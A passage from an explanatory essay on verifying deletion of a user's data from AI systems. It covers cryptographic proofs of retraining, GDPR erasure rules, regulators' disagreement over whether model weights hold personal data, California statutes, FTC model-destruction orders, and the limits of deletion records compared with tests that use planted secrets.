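Groth16, the proof system that Wang and colleagues used, also depends on a deletion that no one can verify. Its setup uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can create convincing proofs of false statements. If the company ran the setup alone, Alice would have to trust it to destroy those numbers. If several independent parties run the setup together, it is secure as long as at least one of them destroys its share.

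### The old model on another machine

A proof of retraining covers only the training it describes. Developers often start from an existing model instead of random weights. If that model had already learned Alice's chat, leaving the chat out of later training wouldn't remove it. The retraining therefore has to start from random weights or from a model whose training the auditor has checked.

The company could also retrain correctly, publish the proof, and keep answering customers with the old model. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT, which *ZK-APEX* cites, produce zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's computation. In principle, the company could attach to each answer a proof that the new model produced it. Trusted hardware could provide a similar guarantee. Either would make it harder to use the old model in public, but no harder to use it on a private machine.

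A proof about the new model doesn't show what happened to the old one. The old model's weights are an ordinary file, and copying them leaves no trace in the retrained model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company with direct access to users' data from secretly passing it on. They consider this unlikely because the data gives the company an advantage over its competitors. But the same advantage is a reason to keep the old model, particularly if the new one performs worse.

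A company could reduce this risk by training its models inside trusted hardware and letting the weights leave only in encrypted form. Destroying the key would then make every copy of the old model unusable, as long as the hardware had never released the key or the readable weights. The company would have to set this up before training on Alice's chat.

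## What privacy law requires a company to prove

Privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased and requires companies to be able to show a regulator that they complied. The evidence is mostly paperwork, and the law doesn't require a technical test. No such test could show that a dishonest company kept no copy of Alice's door code.

### The right to erasure

In the European Union, the right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 applies to controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to use personal data. The company that runs Alice's assistant would normally be a controller. Her door code is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person.

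Alice needs one of six grounds for her request. The most obvious is that the company no longer needs the code for the purpose it was collected for. She could also withdraw her consent, if the company has no other legal basis for keeping the code. The other grounds are that she has successfully objected to the company's use of the code, that the company used it unlawfully, that another law requires the company to erase it, and that the company collected it from a child through an online service.

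The company can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty or official task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. The legal duty must come from EU or national law, so a company under a US court order, like the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

Under Article 12, the company has one month to tell Alice what it has done. It can take two more months if her request is complex or it has received many, but it must tell her about the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. These deadlines are for answering her, while the erasure itself must happen "without undue delay", for which the GDPR sets no fixed number of days.

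Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone who received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Alice asks, the company must also tell her who those recipients are. This could help her find out which outside tools received her code, if the company recorded where its agent sent it.

### Who has to prove what

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to follow the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. One of those principles is to keep personal data no longer than necessary. *The accountability principle*, from the Hellenic DPA, Greece's data protection regulator, describes Article 5(2) as a duty to prove compliance at any time. If Alice complains that her code still exists, the company has to show the regulator what it did, and she doesn't have to find the copy.

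According to the EDPB's *Accountability*, this means in practice companies document what they do with personal data and why. For Alice's request, a company might keep the date it arrived, the decision, a list of the systems it searched, and when each one reported a deletion. Regulators can demand such records and inspect the company's premises and equipment. They can fine a company that violates people's rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

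The GDPR doesn't define "erasure" or set a technical test for it. The EU's highest court came closest to a definition in a 2017 case about exam papers, when it described erasing them as destroying them. That is clear enough for paper, but it doesn't settle whether a company has erased a message if SQLite has only marked its space as free.

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) advises companies to follow "established standards" for erasing data, verify the erasure, and be able to demonstrate it. The advice is not binding, and it doesn't specify which storage standard to follow, how many records to check, or what kind of attack the deletion should withstand. The report also commends companies for using ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, but those standards cover how an organization manages security and quality, so a company could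 meet both and still have Alice's code in an old database page.

### Does a trained model hold personal data?

The right to erasure reaches a model's weights only if they contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed about this.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models do not store personal data. A model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments refers to a person. Training then adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü". The paper contrasts these numbers with identifiers that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or that person's property.

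On this view, Alice could ask for her code to be erased from the assistant's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. A company could also use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully, because only the developer would have broken the law.

The argument from tokens is weak because a computer also stores an ordinary text file as numbers, and no single number in it refers to Alice. It only matters whether someone can get the information back. The EDPB makes this point in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), where it says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

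Hamburg's other argument is stronger. Under EU case law, data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The paper doubts that attacks on language models meet this condition, because they require expertise, they may be illegal, and an attacker needs the training data to tell memorized text from made-up text. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but Hamburg replies that this covered only 25 million queries to the model, not the researchers' time or comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

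The need for training data is an obstacle for researchers trying to measure how much a model has memorized. It would matter much less to a burglar, who could check Alice's door code by trying it.

Memorization also varies from one fact to another. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that it increases with model size, the number of times the text appeared in training, and prompt length. A code that Alice mentioned once is therefore less likely to be recoverable than a politician's birthday that appears on thousands of websites, and a single answer for all language models is hard to defend.

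### The EDPB's test

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, five months after Hamburg's paper, because the Irish regulator had asked for a common position. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, can never count as anonymous.

For any other model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

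- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators should consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. These depend on the training data, the cost and time required, the available technology, and what else an attacker might know. A model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that only employees can use. Regulators should also consider people who were never supposed to have access to the model, so a company can't assume its weights will never leak.

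The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Suppose a developer trains a model on a million users' chats, plants 3,000 secrets among them, and can't extract any. By the formula used earlier for tests that find nothing, up to 0.1% of such secrets could still be extractable. If the same rate applied to the users' own secrets, up to 1,000 people could have a secret at risk. The opinion doesn't say whether a regulator should accept this.

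The EDPB considers a model's resistance to well-known attacks evidence only that it resists those attacks. Regulators should also look at how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether it used methods that limit memorization, and who tested the model, when and how. If they can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, they can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the company, whereas in most of the experiments described earlier it would have left the question open.

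Even if a model is found to contain personal data, the developer doesn't necessarily have to retrain it whenever a user like Alice asks. For models trained on unlawfully processed data, the opinion lists measures ranging from a fine to erasing part of the training data, all of it, or the model itself. The regulator must choose a proportionate measure, considering the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The opinion also mentions techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training as a possible safeguard, but it doesn't say which of the two an erasure request would require.

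The opinion also affects companies that use other developers' models. They should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects that examining how a model was trained would take these companies considerable effort.

The EDPB's view now has more support among regulators than Hamburg's. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, took the EDPB's opinion as the starting point for its 2025 *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. But the opinion is guidance, and courts can reach a different conclusion.

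Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce in response to simple prompts. Neither case decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's, since it also treats information as present in the weights if people can extract it.

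The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same month, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Another concerns sensitive data, such as health records, that a developer finds in a model or its training data. The developer would have to remove the data, but if that took disproportionate effort, the law would explicitly allow the developer to suppress it instead, by keeping it out of the model's outputs and away from other people.

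In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. The changes can take effect only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

### What regulators found when they asked

During 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organizations handle requests for erasure, and the EDPB combined their findings in the report mentioned above. The regulators sent organizations a common questionnaire and received 764 replies. Some regulators also asked for internal documents, and nine opened or continued formal investigations. Because the exercise was mainly a survey, it is better evidence of what organizations say they do than of whether deleted data was actually gone.

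The replies probably overstate how well organizations handle erasure requests. The regulators contacted 7,943 organizations, and four of the regulators that contacted the most got answers from only 0.6–14%. The EDPB suggests that some organizations may not have replied because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation. More than half the replies came from public bodies and few from technology companies, so the results are weak evidence about AI services.

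Nearly two-thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average". Seventeen were concerned that some organizations' procedures for handling requests were missing, incomplete or out of date. Some organizations couldn't find all the data they held about a person. One thought that personal data in emails didn't count. Others closed a user's account and considered the request fulfilled, although the data stayed in their internal systems. An AI company could make the same mistake by removing Alice's chat from her history but leaving the agent's notes.

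Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Some excluded backups from every erasure without giving a reason. One regulator found organizations that deleted data in stages over such long periods that it couldn't tell whether they had met the requirement to avoid undue delay.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that editing a backup may be unwise, because a company might need an intact copy after an attack. A company that leaves its backups unedited should record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The EDPB is considering guidance on how quickly companies must delete data from backups, but for now they have to set their own deadlines.

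Two of the practices the report praises have technical weaknesses. Some organizations replace personal data in a backup with random characters, but on a flash drive this can leave the old data in place. Another organization uses a tool that collects everything about a person from all its systems, moves it to a separate system that employees can't open, and erases it a month later. This keeps staff from using the data, but it also creates a new, complete copy.

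Many organizations anonymize data instead of deleting them, usually to keep their statistics. This is acceptable if it works, because the GDPR does not cover data that no longer relate to an identifiable person. But several regulators found organizations that had only replaced names with codes or hidden part of a record. Some large organizations used weaker methods than medium-sized ones. Anonymizing an agent's memory would be particularly difficult. Replacing "Alice" with "User 5531" in a summary would not help if the text still described her building, her dog and her door code.

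Some organizations also had no record of why they had refused requests, and some didn't know how many they had refused. The EDPB praises others whose software automatically records each deletion as proof. Such a record is useful evidence that someone processed the request, but it has the same weakness as a deletion receipt.

Few erasure disputes seem to reach the question of whether deleted data still exists. One regulator reported that most complaints about erasure concerned delays or refusals, and another reported that in most cases the organization was entitled to keep the data. The Dutch regulator fined a company €6,000 for ignoring requests and having no method for dealing with them. Finland's regulator fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. Regulators could establish these violations without searching a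 drive for deleted records.

### California's rules for AI systems and data brokers

Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed about whether an AI model can contain personal data, but California has answered the question by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy act to say that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

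Under this wording, an assistant contains personal information if it can produce Alice's code, so nobody has to decide whether its weights store the code. Alice could gather evidence herself by asking the assistant questions. It would be much harder for the company to prove by the same method that the assistant can't produce the code.

AB 1008 leaves open what the company must then do. It refers to AI systems, which include filters as well as models, so a company might argue that blocking the code in every answer is enough. Alice could reply that the code is still in the weights and that filters can fail.

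California's right to delete is narrower than Europe's in one respect, because it covers only information a business collected from the person making the request. It covers Alice's own message but probably not one in which her building manager mentioned the same code, even if the manager's message is the reason the assistant still has the code.

The state's regulations are clearer than the GDPR about backups. A business must permanently erase the information from its existing systems, anonymize it, or combine it with other people's data so that it no longer describes an individual. It can leave archives and backups alone until it restores them or uses them for a sale, a disclosure or another commercial purpose. It must also keep records of requests and its responses for at least two years. A company can therefore comply while last night's backup still contains 74200.

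A separate law, the Delete Act of 2023, covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California residents can use a state platform to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the matching records, and keep deleting any new information they acquire about the same people. Brokers that don't comply face a fine of $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days would cost $6 million.

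The Act doesn't cover an AI company's dealings with its own users, so Alice couldn't use the platform to clear her assistant's memory. She could use it if a broker had bought information about her from an app that her assistant used.

From January 2028, an independent auditor must check each broker's compliance every three years, and the state's privacy agency can ask for the report. The GDPR doesn't require regular outside audits of erasure. But the Act doesn't specify how an auditor should look for leftover copies. An auditor who only read the broker's procedures and deletion logs would learn much less than one who also tested the deletion with planted records.

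### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times required companies to destroy models as well as data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts even though it had promised to delete them. Under a 2021 order, the company had to delete those photos, the embeddings it had calculated from users' faces, and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. As proof, it had to send the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletions.

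In 2022, the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models built with it. As in the earlier settlement, they had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

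Later orders followed the same approach. In 2023, Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The drugstore chain Rite Aid had to delete the images from its facial recognition system and everything it had developed from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them and ask for written confirmation, so the evidence included statements from companies that were not subject to the order.

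These orders require the company to destroy the whole model, so nobody has to solve the hardest problem in machine unlearning, which is finding out whether one person's influence remains in the weights. The orders also cover models developed only partly with the data, so a company can't comply by training a new version on top of the old one. But the remedy suits a photo app better than a commercial language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and learned from millions of people. Destroying such a model over a single chat would be hard to defend as proportionate.

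A sworn statement gives no more technical information than a deletion receipt, but a signer who lies risks prosecution. The company also risks further penalties if an employee reports a surviving copy or one turns up in a lawsuit. These risks discourage deliberate deception, but they don't help when the signer doesn't know a copy exists.

### Records or tests?

The kinds of evidence that regulators accept can catch different mistakes from the ones that technical tests find.

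| Evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own record of a deletion | A request that nobody handled | A delete command that left data behind |
| A sworn statement | Little directly, though it discourages lying | An honest mistake or an unknown copy |
| An audit of procedures | A system that nobody thought to include | A tool that doesn't work as its manual describes |
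| A search for planted secrets | Data left in the places searched | Copies elsewhere and rare failures |

There is a good case for accepting records. No company could obey a rule that required it to prove that no copy exists anywhere. About 70% of the organizations in the European survey received fewer than ten erasure requests a year, and it would make little sense for a school or a town council to hire a forensic examiner for each one. Checking a real request can also work against its purpose, because searching for Alice's code after the deletion requires keeping a copy of it. The survey also suggests that many failures are basic, such as having no procedure or never having considered backups, and organizations need to fix these before anyone examines their flash memory.

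The objection is that records show only that the company tried to delete Alice's information, and she cares whether it is gone. An operator could have correctly documented every deletion in Mem0 while the delete function was saving the text to a history file. The drive that reported success but erased nothing would also have left a clean record. Neither failure involved dishonesty, and an auditor reviewing the paperwork would probably have approved both deletions.

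The cost of testing is a better argument against checking every request than against checking every system. An operator can test deletion by planting secrets in a copy of its service, without touching anyone's real data. It would need to repeat the test only when the software or storage changed. Recovering a deleted secret would reveal a fault that affected every user, so one test could be worth more than thousands of individual deletion records. A small organization could rely on its software supplier's tests if it used the same version and settings.

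Regulators already expect a developer that claims its model is anonymous to have reports of the attacks it tried and their results. The EDPB also advises verifying ordinary erasure, even though a leftover database row is much easier to find than a fact stored in eight billion model weights. That advice doesn't mention attacks.
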